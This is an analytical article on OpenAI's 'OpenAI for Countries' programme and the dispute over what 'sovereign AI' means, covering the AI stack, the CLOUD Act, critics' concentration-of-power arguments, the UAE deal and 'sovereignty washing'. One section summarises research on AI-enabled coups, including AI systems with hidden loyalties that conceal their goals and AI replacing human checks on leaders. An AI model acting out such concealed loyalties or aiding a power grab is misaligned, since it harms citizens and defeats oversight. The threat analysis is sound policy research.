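# OpenAI for Countries: the concentration-of-power critiques and the dispute over "sovereign AI"

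## The offer of May 2025 and the meanings of "sovereign AI"

OpenAI for Countries is a programme of partnerships between national governments and OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 7 May 2025 and runs it in coordination with the US government. A partner country can get data centres within its borders, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and institutions, and money for local start-ups.

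Critics object that the programme lets one company do the work of a state, and that it ties partner countries to that company and to the US government in the name of sovereignty. OpenAI answers that very few countries can build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so most are better off adapting someone else's. Much of the disagreement is about what a country must control to count as sovereign, and AI involves several things it could control.

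### The AI stack

An AI service runs on layers of equipment and software, which engineers call a stack. Different parties can hold different layers, and each layer gives its holder a different kind of power.

Energy is at the bottom. A state usually owns or regulates its grid, so it can refuse a data centre power and land, which gives it some bargaining strength even against very large companies. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has lobbied the Japanese government to generate more electricity for AI, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*.

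The chip supplier and its government both decide who can compute at all. US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026). Switching from Nvidia to a rival later is also expensive, because it requires rewriting a lot of code.

The data centre is the building where the chips run. Its operator decides who may enter and whose work runs first. When OpenAI and its partners planned a site in Norway, for example, they said they would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority and offer the surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe.

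Cloud operators use software to divide up the machines and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of this market. An operator can suspend a customer and hand over any of the customer's data it can read. Storing the data locally gives a customer only limited protection, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities compel US companies to produce data they control wherever it is stored. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that technical controls do not remove the exposure to US jurisdiction, and this reading seems right.

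A model's developer decides what it will refuse, when it changes and when to withdraw it. Customers cannot inspect proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT, or retrain them independently. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download them and run the model without further permission. Applications run on top of the model. Whoever builds a tutoring app or a benefits assistant chooses what the pupil or claimant sees, and can sometimes switch the underlying model.

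Strength in one layer does not make up for weakness in another. A country can own the land, the power station and the building and still need a US government licence for the chips and OpenAI's permission to use the model.

### How Nvidia spread the term

Worry about foreign control of digital systems predates the current AI boom. A 2010 Chinese government white paper asserted sovereignty over the internet within China's borders. The phrase "sovereign AI", however, became common mainly through Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own. He put it more bluntly to investors, VentureBeat reported, saying that countries must not export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them".

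Huang took the message to heads of government in Dubai on 12 February 2024. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said of national AI infrastructure, according to BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). In Nvidia's own write-up, Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*, Huang advises a developing country to start by putting its language and cultural data into its own large language model, and adds that this is neither very costly nor very hard.

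Within weeks, Lee's post *What Is Sovereign AI?* defined the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". *The sovereignty trap* (DFRLab, 2024) dates the post to 28 February 2024 and notes that by May Nvidia was describing sovereign AI to shareholders as a "multibillion dollar" line of business. By 2026 that business reportedly brought in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue.

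Nvidia's definition is demanding, but it conveniently counts a data center full of Nvidia chips as the country's "own infrastructure", even though the country can neither make the chips nor be sure of replacing them. Nvidia equates sovereignty with owning hardware because it sells hardware, while OpenAI, which sells the use of models it keeps, equates sovereignty with adapted access, as discussed below.

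Nvidia has since edited the Dubai post on its site. By August 2026 the headline read "Every Country Needs AI", and "sovereign AI" in the text had become "AI adapted for each country". It is unclear what the change means, since another post on the site still used "sovereign AI" freely at the time.

### Four senses of sovereignty, and a sliding scale

Political scientists found the word "sovereignty" ambiguous long before chip companies started using it. Yew and colleagues borrow a scheme from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguished four things that states mean by the word.

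Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate the goods, people, capital and information that cross a state's border. European projects to build clouds that keep data inside the EU are attempts to regain it. Domestic sovereignty concerns authority within a state and whether that authority has effective control. Groups other than the state can also claim it. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights against the federal government to own, control, access and possess their data.

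Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outside actors out of a country's structures of authority. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, described the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea regards as its own, as disputed with Japan, and the answer spurred Korean efforts to build national models. International legal sovereignty is the recognition that states give one another. Singapore and Rwanda sought something like this when they developed the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which they presented at the United Nations in 2024. The idea was that small countries would have more influence if they formed a coalition and pooled their demand and talent.

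OpenAI and its critics can both be right about the same project, because it can strengthen a country in one of these senses and weaken it in another. An OpenAI data centre in a partner country helps that country regulate data that would otherwise leave. But it does not keep outside actors out of the country's structures of authority, and it may well bring one in if ministries come to rely on the model.

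Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, give up on the yes-or-no question altogether. The two work at the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree across data ($D$), computing infrastructure ($C$), models ($M$) and norms ($N$), the last meaning how far a system embeds local languages and values. Each is a capacity between 0 and 1, and a country's sovereignty is a weighted sum:

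$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

The weights sum to 1 and reflect what the government cares about. Spending raises each capacity, with diminishing returns. Control of models also gets a bonus proportional to $D \times C$, so money for models achieves less where data or computing lags.

Against sovereignty the planner sets openness, $O$, which runs from 0 (no foreign involvement) to 1 (full integration). Openness brings benefits of $g\ln(1+kO)$, which flatten out as it grows, and an exposure cost of $pO$. If $\alpha$ is the weight on sovereignty and $\lambda$ the sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is the point where one more unit brings as much benefit as it adds in risk:

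$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

This holds as long as the result falls between 0 and 1. A government that fears exposure more should open less, but closing completely is best only when the first unit of openness does more harm than good.

This is a useful corrective to talk of self-sufficiency, which no country has, but two of its simplifications matter for the OpenAI dispute. The weighted sum lets plentiful data compensate for a missing AI model, whereas in a real stack the service would stop. The linear cost treats the last step into dependence as no more dangerous than the first, though Singh and Sengupta say that a steeper curve could replace it. Critics of OpenAI worry about a more abrupt harm, in which a supplier or its government cuts off a service that a whole administration has come to depend on.

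### What OpenAI offered

The programme grew out of Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had announced in January 2025 with President Trump, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* that many countries had asked for their own Stargates. The offer had five parts.

OpenAI would help build data centres inside the partner country, to "support the sovereignty of a country's data". It would give citizens a customised ChatGPT for uses such as health care, education and public services. It would keep developing security and safety controls for its models, including the physical security of the sites. OpenAI and the partner would raise a national start-up fund from local capital and OpenAI's own. Partner countries would invest in expanding the global Stargate project and thus, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership". The initial goal was ten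 projects with countries or regions. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under way by June 2026.

The word "sovereignty" occurs once in the launch text, where it applies only to data. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which keeps data in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. An in-country data centre that runs OpenAI's proprietary models provides localisation. Whether it provides any data sovereignty depends on who operates it and under whose law, and the launch text specifies neither. By February 2026 OpenAI was applying the word to AI itself, writing in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us".

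In May 2025, OpenAI put more emphasis on "democratic AI" than on "sovereign AI". It defined democratic AI as the development, use and deployment of AI in ways that protect and incorporate long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were that people decide for themselves how to use and steer AI, governments cannot use it "to amass control", and companies compete freely in an open market. OpenAI argued that these principles spread the benefits of AI widely and "discourage the concentration of power". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

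OpenAI itself said the programme should prevent the concentration of power, so critics have been able to hold it to its own standard. However, the definition identifies governments as the danger and offers only market competition as a remedy for corporate power, in a document that proposes to make one company a country's partner in data centres, public services and start-up finance. OpenAI later addressed this gap, at least in words, when its general principles of April 2026 warned of a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power through superintelligence. The definition also describes a way of building and using AI but sets no requirements for a partner country's form of government, which left room for a first deal with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025.

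### The security paper and the September principles

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI linked the announcement to a short paper on security. In it, OpenAI wrote that three principles guide the programme: to "extend and maintain our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. None of them mentions control by the partner country. The paper is also more specific about investment than the launch text, which referred to the global Stargate project. The paper refers to commitments from partner nations to invest in Stargate "here in the U.S."

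The paper also bars any person or organisation from accessing OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without OpenAI's direct approval. This is ordinary good practice against theft and sabotage, and it presumably concerns people who could reach the inside of the system rather than ordinary ChatGPT users. But it also applies to the host government. OpenAI will also assess the risk of each new model before deployment, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain sites under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. OpenAI could therefore withhold its newest model from a country that had paid for a data centre.

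OpenAI (2025) stated the purpose even more openly in a policy paper of June 2025, which called new infrastructure vital to ensuring that AI around the world rests on American rather than Chinese technology. Governments that read these public documents knew the purpose of the offer. Some people on the buyers' side seemed resigned to it. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, shared a stage in Malaysia that May with OpenAI's Jason Kwon and suggested that countries use open-source models for particular jobs, such as government services, when other costs grow too high. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

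OpenAI moved some way in that direction in August, when it released open-weight models and, in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), said it was integrating them into the programme. The approval rule loses most of its effect for these models, because a partner with its own chips can keep running a downloaded copy whatever OpenAI later decides. They were the most capable open-weight models OpenAI had made, but they were separate from the proprietary models behind ChatGPT.

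On 12 September 2025 OpenAI added a line to the programme's launch page with a link to the principles that guide it. OpenAI does not seem to have published a separate paper on these principles. The link most likely leads to the "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, because the edition of the same date contained them. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the red-line principles cover every deployment under OpenAI for Countries.

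They added limits on use. OpenAI undertakes that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, among other severe harms, and that it will not allow their use for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Neither of the May documents had named a use that OpenAI would refuse a partner government. OpenAI also promises that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. A government can still censor ChatGPT by law, but OpenAI says ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

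The September principles left the May terms on access, investment and American leadership unchanged. They also depend on OpenAI keeping control of its models. The *Model Spec* puts fixed rules first, then system-level rules that only OpenAI can supply, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. A ministry that builds a service on OpenAI's models would presumably rank as a developer. This ranking stops the ministry from turning the model against its citizens, but it also leaves final authority with OpenAI, which can revise the document when it likes.

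OpenAI's promises about transparency and localisation are binding only for the products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, but does not require it. That group would seem to include school systems and ministries with their own subscriptions, which are the customers the programme exists to win.

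## The first objections in 2025: a company acting for a state and like a state

The first objections came within a week of the launch and raised three worries about who would gain power. One is that the US government would gain it, because OpenAI has to obey American law. Another is that OpenAI would gain it, by taking over the work through which governments deal with their citizens. The most drastic is that a handful of people, in a company or a government, could use advanced AI to seize control outright. Critics often combined these worries, though they partly conflict. For example, the more firmly the US government controls OpenAI, the less OpenAI resembles an independent power.

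### An instrument of Washington

In June 2025, Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University and former member of the European Parliament, argued against Washington's role in a Financial Times article, *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. She pointed to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Because OpenAI is an American company and had promised to work closely with the US government, Schaake could not see how it could offer anyone sovereignty over data.

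Schaake then discussed how access to American services could be cut off. Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. By Schaake's account, Ukrainian officials lost access in March to satellite imagery from Maxar, an American company, while the Trump administration was pushing Ukraine to negotiate. She asked readers to imagine how much more leverage the US would have if it could turn off a country's AI.

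Microsoft disputes the story and has said that it never suspended its services to the ICC. But Schaake reported only that one sanctioned official lost an account, which could be true even if the court as a whole kept its services. The case is therefore decent evidence that sanctions can cut a named person off from American services, but much weaker evidence that Washington would cut off a whole administration.

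Schaake also wrote that a partner country's AI infrastructure would contain a "critical backdoor" for the US, describing a legal power as if it were a technical one. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that anyone who knows of it can use without asking. Under the CLOUD Act, an American authority serves an order on the company, which can contest it in court and otherwise has to produce the data itself. A partner government could therefore inspect all the code and find no sign of this power. The surest protection is for OpenAI never to hold the data. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds would protect stored files, but it helps less with an AI service, because the model normally has to process the text in readable form.

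The power to switch a service off comes from laws such as those on sanctions and export controls, not from the CLOUD Act. A government worried about spying therefore has different laws to fear than one worried about blackmail, but a data centre at home protects neither as long as OpenAI runs the service.

American officials and executives openly wanted other countries to depend on American AI. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that other countries should be able to use OpenAI's models and "sort of be in our orbit" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He also said that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips to the applications (Hendrix, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, 2025). Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, doubted that a close partnership with Washington was the best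 way to spread democratic AI while democracy was faltering in the United States. He also noted that politicians in both parties wanted to sell American AI abroad. The Republican Ted Cruz wanted other countries to "buy American", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted five leading democracies to tell the world whom to buy from.

The best reason to doubt that Washington would use a cut-off lightly comes from the same hearing. Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD, warned that countries which find American technology hard to obtain will choose whatever is available, including Chinese technology. Cantwell objected to treating export controls as something the president "whips out in trade negotiations". Every cut-off gives other customers a reason to look elsewhere, which puts American market share at risk. That risk restrains Washington, but probably least in a crisis, when a government cares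 more about other things than market share. It did not prevent a US restriction on foreign nationals in June 2026, after which OpenAI's rival Anthropic shut off some of its models altogether, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

OpenAI was open about its closeness to Washington. In its security paper of May 2025, it said it was already talking to the officials who oversee export controls. It defended itself by arguing that the realistic alternative is Chinese. In June, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025), it said that Zhipu AI, a developer backed by the Chinese government, was courting governments as an alternative to OpenAI for Countries. A unit of the Saudi oil company Aramco had also invested in Zhipu, which suggests that governments friendly to Washington were keeping their options open.

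Hendrix had already questioned whether countries must choose between the two camps, since a third supplier may prove good enough. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise finds that middle powers have gained considerable freedom by dealing with both the US and China while building parts of the stack themselves. OpenAI's reply is therefore stronger for a country that needs the best available model than for one that would accept a cheaper, adequate one.

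The open-weight models of August 2025 were a more substantial answer. When a ministry runs one on its own machines, OpenAI cannot control it and receives no data that an American authority could demand. OpenAI recommended the models for places where data cannot leave the country. In the same post, it called AI models "a form of soft power" and hoped that these would draw "swing states" towards democratic AI. So even the offer that most weakens Schaake's argument was meant to extend American influence, though in a much milder form, because no one can threaten to withdraw a model that the customer already has.

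### A company doing a state's work

Other critics worried less about Washington than about OpenAI itself. In Computerworld's *OpenAI offers help promoting AI outside the US*, an analyst named Jackson described disintermediation, in which technology companies take over the relationship between democratic governments and their citizens by supplying information and services that people used to get from the state.

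When someone asks a ministry whether they qualify for a housing benefit, officials learn what confuses people, and a minister has to answer for bad advice. If the person asks a customised ChatGPT instead, OpenAI's product receives the question and writes the reply, and the ministry may learn only what OpenAI passes on. Jackson concluded that the government would no longer own the relationship with its citizens because "OpenAI captures that".

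This follows only if citizens deal with OpenAI's product directly and OpenAI controls the exchange. A government can use the company's models without meeting either condition. Abu Dhabi, for example, has begun using them to check permit and certificate applications against its rules, starting with food imports, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The emirate's government says officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The computing runs on chips inside the country.

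An importer in Abu Dhabi still applies to a public authority and gets its decision from an official, so this is not disintermediation. The danger in such a system is that busy officials approve whatever the model recommends, and it is unclear from the government's own description whether they do. The risk Jackson had in mind could still arise elsewhere in the country, since OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

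Jackson also saw a conflict of interest in OpenAI's offer to help countries with safety controls for a technology from which it profits, and placed this within a wider shift from public rules towards private companies' best practices. This objection seems harder to answer, because it applies even when officials make every decision. In the security paper, OpenAI wrote of itself and the United States that "we can set the global standard for AI infrastructure". Companies often set technical standards, but OpenAI's rules also determine what a ministry may instruct a model to do.

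Whether this makes OpenAI something like a state depends on how one defines a state, and *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) collects several definitions. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly over legitimate force. The East India Company nearly met that definition, with a private army, a system of government and taxes of its own. OpenAI is far from meeting it, since it has no soldiers or police and cannot tax people, pass laws or imprison anyone. It relies on states' courts to enforce its contracts and often on their grids to power its machines, and the US government can refuse the licences it needs for chips abroad.

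The political scientist Robert Rotberg instead measured the capacity of states by how well they deliver the most important public goods, including health care and education, both of which OpenAI named in its launch offer. By this measure, a company could do much of a state's work without using force. But governments have always hired contractors, and building a road does not make a private firm a government. A contractor gains public power when the government can no longer replace it. OpenAI is a supplier if a ministry keeps its records, its expertise and a tested alternative, but if the ministry has let all three go, OpenAI has acquired some public power, even if it is still called a supplier in the contract.

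Scholars disagree about how far this can go. Singh and Reuel cite Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta, who see the largest technology companies as quasi-sovereign powers that govern through digital infrastructure and algorithms. They also cite a dissenting paper, which argues that such companies are unlikely to replace states because economic power is not aimed at replacing political power and cannot necessarily do so. The paper still warns that rich companies may "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political authority.

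Singh and Reuel argue that states and companies can strengthen or weaken each other and need not be rivals. A company strengthens a state when it improves public services or helps the state monitor its people. States can push back with fines, antitrust law, audits and control of the electricity supply. But the framework draws on cases from the US, the EU, China and Russia, and a small partner country has much less leverage over OpenAI than the European Commission does.

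Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, was concerned about the company making the state stronger. In remarks that Hendrix quotes, Bogen said that AI in people's own languages could be valuable, but that partnerships with states raise "serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands". Technology companies have struggled with such demands for two decades. A government might want to know what a dissident asked ChatGPT, or insist that the chatbot avoid a subject.

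Jackson feared that OpenAI would be too independent of its partner governments, while Bogen feared that it would not be independent enough. Both could be right about different countries, since a poor democracy may lack the expertise to supervise OpenAI, while a rich autocracy can demand obedience in exchange for access to its market. OpenAI answered Bogen's concern with its red-line principles, which *Our approach to localization* repeats. They are a real commitment, but OpenAI enforces them itself and would have to do so against a paying partner.

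### Seizing power with AI

The most serious worry comes from a literature that is not about OpenAI for Countries, so applying it to the programme is an inference. Forethought, a research organisation, published *AI-Enabled Coups* on 15 April 2025, three weeks before the launch. The paper considers AI far more capable than anything available that spring, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three ways in which such AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a state.

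The most intuitive concern is that AI could replace the people a leader depends on. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of them may refuse. A leader who replaces them with personally loyal AI systems no longer has to persuade people to obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it follow presidential directives with minimal legal checks.

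OpenAI for Countries could make this harder. OpenAI's rules rank above a ministry's instructions, so a president could not simply order a ChatGPT-based system to help persecute the opposition. The model's refusals would partly replace the check that stubborn civil servants used to provide. But if many governments rely on OpenAI, its leaders, or a US government able to compel them, could weaken that check in every partner country at once.

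The second mechanism Forethought describes is a hidden loyalty, where an AI system could appear to serve the law while secretly advancing the interests of a few people. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, because a chief executive could have an obedient AI workforce build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them.

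A shared supplier makes this mechanism much more dangerous. An entire AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems, so if twenty governments ran versions of the same model, a conspirator would need to corrupt only that model. Running the model on computers inside a customer's country does not let the customer inspect it. Forethought recommends independent audits and wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several providers. OpenAI's launch terms do not forbid this, but a national data centre and a nationwide ChatGPT make it less likely that anyone will pay for a second system.

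The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials can use the most capable AI, they can plan, persuade and hack better than everyone who might stop them. OpenAI has the right to withhold a new model from a particular site. There are good safety reasons for this, but a partner government could then be using an older model while people at OpenAI use a better one.

However, the programme could also reduce this danger. Forethought itself asks developers to share their capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders, and bringing advanced AI to many governments does some of that. In August 2025 OpenAI argued similarly that its open-weight models would help keep AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". It later made resisting the consolidation of power one of its policy principles in *Our approach to public policy*.

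The argument is persuasive for models that governments can keep, but less so for a service, because many people can use a service while very few decide who gets the next version. People attempting a coup need an advantage over those who would resist it, and a supplier that can withdraw the resisters' access still has one. I think wider use therefore protects against the concentration of power only to the extent that it also gives more people control.

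### The deal with the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's first partner under the programme was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. Schaake pointed out in the Financial Times that Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 and classed it as "Not Free". The US State Department had also documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there.

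The deal also involved both governments from the start. In mid-May 2025 the two countries' presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus builds on a technology agreement between the two governments. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

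These terms support the argument about Washington better than either of Schaake's examples. The US government obtained a change in the UAE's relations with China before the machines were running, without needing to threaten to turn anything off. The UAE agreed to this and got scarce chips in return, but it gave up some of the freedom to deal with both the US and China that other middle powers have kept. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the American aims in much the same way, as tying the Gulf's digital infrastructure to US rather than Chinese technology and securing new markets.

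The deal is harder to reconcile with "democratic AI", which OpenAI had defined to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. That principle is especially relevant here because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the campus project.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the programme that month, using the UAE as his example. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Kwon meant that countries would decide what to do with AI even if they could not afford to build their own. This does not fully answer Schaake, because OpenAI can stop serving a model, while the maker of a car engine cannot usually stop it after the sale. It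 also strengthens Bogen's objection, since a defender of human rights would fear steering by an unelected government.

Chris Lehane's defence was more general and came before the Emirati deal. Lehane had told Axios at the launch that the world has to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. By that reasoning, it is better for the UAE to build with an American company than with a Chinese one. In recommendations to the US government, OpenAI had already classed "the entire world" apart from China and its "few allies" as democratically aligned, according to McKay in *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. The UAE qualifies only because this definition depends on a country's alliances rather than on how it is governed.

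A better defence of the deal would be that it could benefit users. Singh and Reuel suggest that generative AI could help people under repressive governments get past propaganda and find uncensored information. If ChatGPT gives Emiratis franker answers than their newspapers do, the deal may do some democratic good even though the UAE is not a democracy. But OpenAI would have to resist the demands Bogen described, and it has very strong commercial reasons to give in.

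The alliance with Washington also brought a physical danger that neither Schaake nor Hendrix had raised. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, which stands near an air base that hosts American troops, as a potential target. The Straits Times reported that by September Emirati officials were considering spreading the later phases of the campus across the country and putting some facilities underground, with missile interceptors to protect them. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

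## Late 2025 to mid-2026: the argument that "sovereignty" had become a product label

The first critics of OpenAI for Countries asked who would gain power from it. Over the following year, other critics argued that American companies selling "sovereign" clouds, chips and models around the world had changed the meaning of the word to market their products. Most of these critics wrote about Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia and mentioned OpenAI briefly or not at all, so it isn't obvious how much of their argument applies to OpenAI's deals.

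### Sovereignty as a service

The phrase "sovereignty-as-a-service" plays on "software as a service", the industry's term for programs that customers rent by subscription. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa used it in a 2024 conference paper, *Big Tech Sovereignty*, and developed the idea in a journal article the following year.

*Sovereignty-as-a-service* (Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, 2025) examines the web pages and product descriptions with which Microsoft, Amazon and Google launched "digital sovereignty" programmes in 2022 and 2023. Amazon defined digital sovereignty as "having control over digital assets". Microsoft defined data sovereignty as data being under the customer's control and governed by local law. Google built an online tool that assesses a client's needs and then recommends Google Cloud services. The paper argues that these programmes turn sovereignty from something a political community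 exercises over companies into something companies provide to it. Grohmann asked "Is this a joke?" about Amazon's programme in an interview with the AI Now Institute.

Marketing copy is good evidence of how a company uses a word, but it doesn't reliably show what a customer can do under the contract. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa did not set out to study government purchases, though they mention that Brazil's government talks about sovereignty while buying "sovereign" cloud services from Amazon.

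Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) worry about the subscription itself in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, because a supplier that can update software remotely can also turn it off. They compare such deals to the build-operate-transfer schemes of the nineteenth century, in which European companies built railways, ports and telegraph lines in places where their governments wanted influence. If anything, the comparison is too favorable to subscriptions, because those schemes were at least supposed to end with a transfer of ownership, while a government can subscribe to ChatGPT for decades without owning any of it.

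### When is it sovereignty washing?

"Sovereignty washing" is a harsher charge, modelled on "greenwashing". Sukumar (2025), in *Tech’s ‘Sovereignty Washing’ in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, describes it as a cosmetic response to worries about data, one that gives European regulators no meaningful control. France's digital minister used the term at a cloud summit in 2025. Every large American cloud company has sold a "sovereign cloud" in Europe since 2020. At first the worry was privacy, because the EU's highest court had just struck down the main agreement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. After Trump returned to office, customers began to fear that American companies would cut them off.

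Sukumar's most telling example of a cut-off is Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. In July 2025 Nayara said that Microsoft had restricted the company's access to its own data and tools, reportedly to comply with EU rather than US sanctions. This is better evidence than the Khan case that a supplier will cut off a whole organisation, though Nayara is a company, not a government. It also suggests that an Indian customer would be no safer with a European supplier, which would presumably have had to obey the same sanctions.

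European cloud companies want a strict definition of sovereignty. A March 2026 letter backed by CISPE, their trade body, asked the European Commission to define it by control, meaning effective ownership of the technology and protection from foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. An office in the EU would not be enough, according to Briefly's *Don't let hyperscalers hijack digital sovereignty, EC told*. The definition would help CISPE's members against their American competitors, but it may be too strict even for them. Meinhardt and colleagues looked at smaller companies around the world that sell sovereign AI and found that all of them relied on foreign suppliers for something important, such as Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese manufacturing or models from foreign labs. EuroStack, an initiative for home-grown European digital infrastructure, would have the same difficulty with chips.

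A fairer test is to compare the label with what the customer could do in a dispute. If a government buys data residency and its data stay in the country, nobody has misled it, even if the supplier keeps every other power. The charge is true when a company sells "sovereign AI" to a government that could not refuse a foreign demand for its data, keep the service running after a cut-off or move to another supplier at a bearable cost, unless the company says plainly which of these the government cannot do.

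Sukumar is as worried about the dangers of real control as about those of fake control. Amazon plans to make its European system for looking up internet addresses European-owned and European-run. It also plans a European authority to issue the certificates used to verify websites' identities, under a parent company whose managers will include a government security official. Sukumar fears that governments in developing countries will demand the same, and that autocratic ones will use it to control what people can reach online.

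### The comparison with oil

In January 2026 Yew and colleagues added a historical comparison to the argument. They analysed the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from the big cloud companies and from developers of open and multilingual models. They compared their findings with histories of American and British oil companies in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry.

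Aramco, now Saudi Arabia's state oil company, was then American. It called its business in the kingdom the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to tell appealing stories about the partnership, in which science and technology were building a modern nation. The monarchy encouraged these stories, which helped it press its claims to land, and Aramco kept the royal support it needed to extract oil. Yew and colleagues find the same talk of partnership and national leadership in Nvidia's posts. As with Aramco, both sides can benefit from the story, since a government that announces a sovereign AI project looks modern and capable.

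In the Iranian example, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, responded to repeated disputes with Iran over profits and labour with mathematical formulas for the royalties it owed. Iran could bargain over a formula and might get more money, but while the two sides argued about the formula, they were not arguing about whether a British company should control the oil. Yew and colleagues suggest that "sovereignty controls" such as encryption have a similar effect for cloud companies. A ministry may spend months negotiating over who holds the encryption keys and never discuss whether it should depend on the company at all.

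New agreements in the 1970s gave the producing countries more authority on paper, but these countries still had little ability to scrutinise what the companies did. Most engineering and research took place elsewhere. British oil companies' training programmes aimed to make workers more productive rather than to produce experts who could run an oil operation.

This part of the comparison seems the most useful for judging OpenAI, which Yew and colleagues otherwise discuss only in passing. They note that OpenAI promoted its Norwegian project as "sovereign AI" for the benefit of Norway's people and brought ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, to Estonia. They worry that the same companies supply the computers, the models and the lessons. They propose that governments measure technology transfer by separating training in one supplier's tools from skills that would work with any supplier. By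 that measure, a national programme that teaches every pupil to use ChatGPT well could count as almost no technology transfer.

Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies paid for something the host country had, whereas AI companies sell something it lacks. Oil is also tied to a place, while Nvidia presents AI as something every country can produce. They respond that AI companies may be taking resources while appearing only to sell. OpenAI's partnership with Iceland gives this some support. Meinhardt and colleagues cite it as a case of a country trading high-quality data for access to AI, in this instance data for preserving its language.

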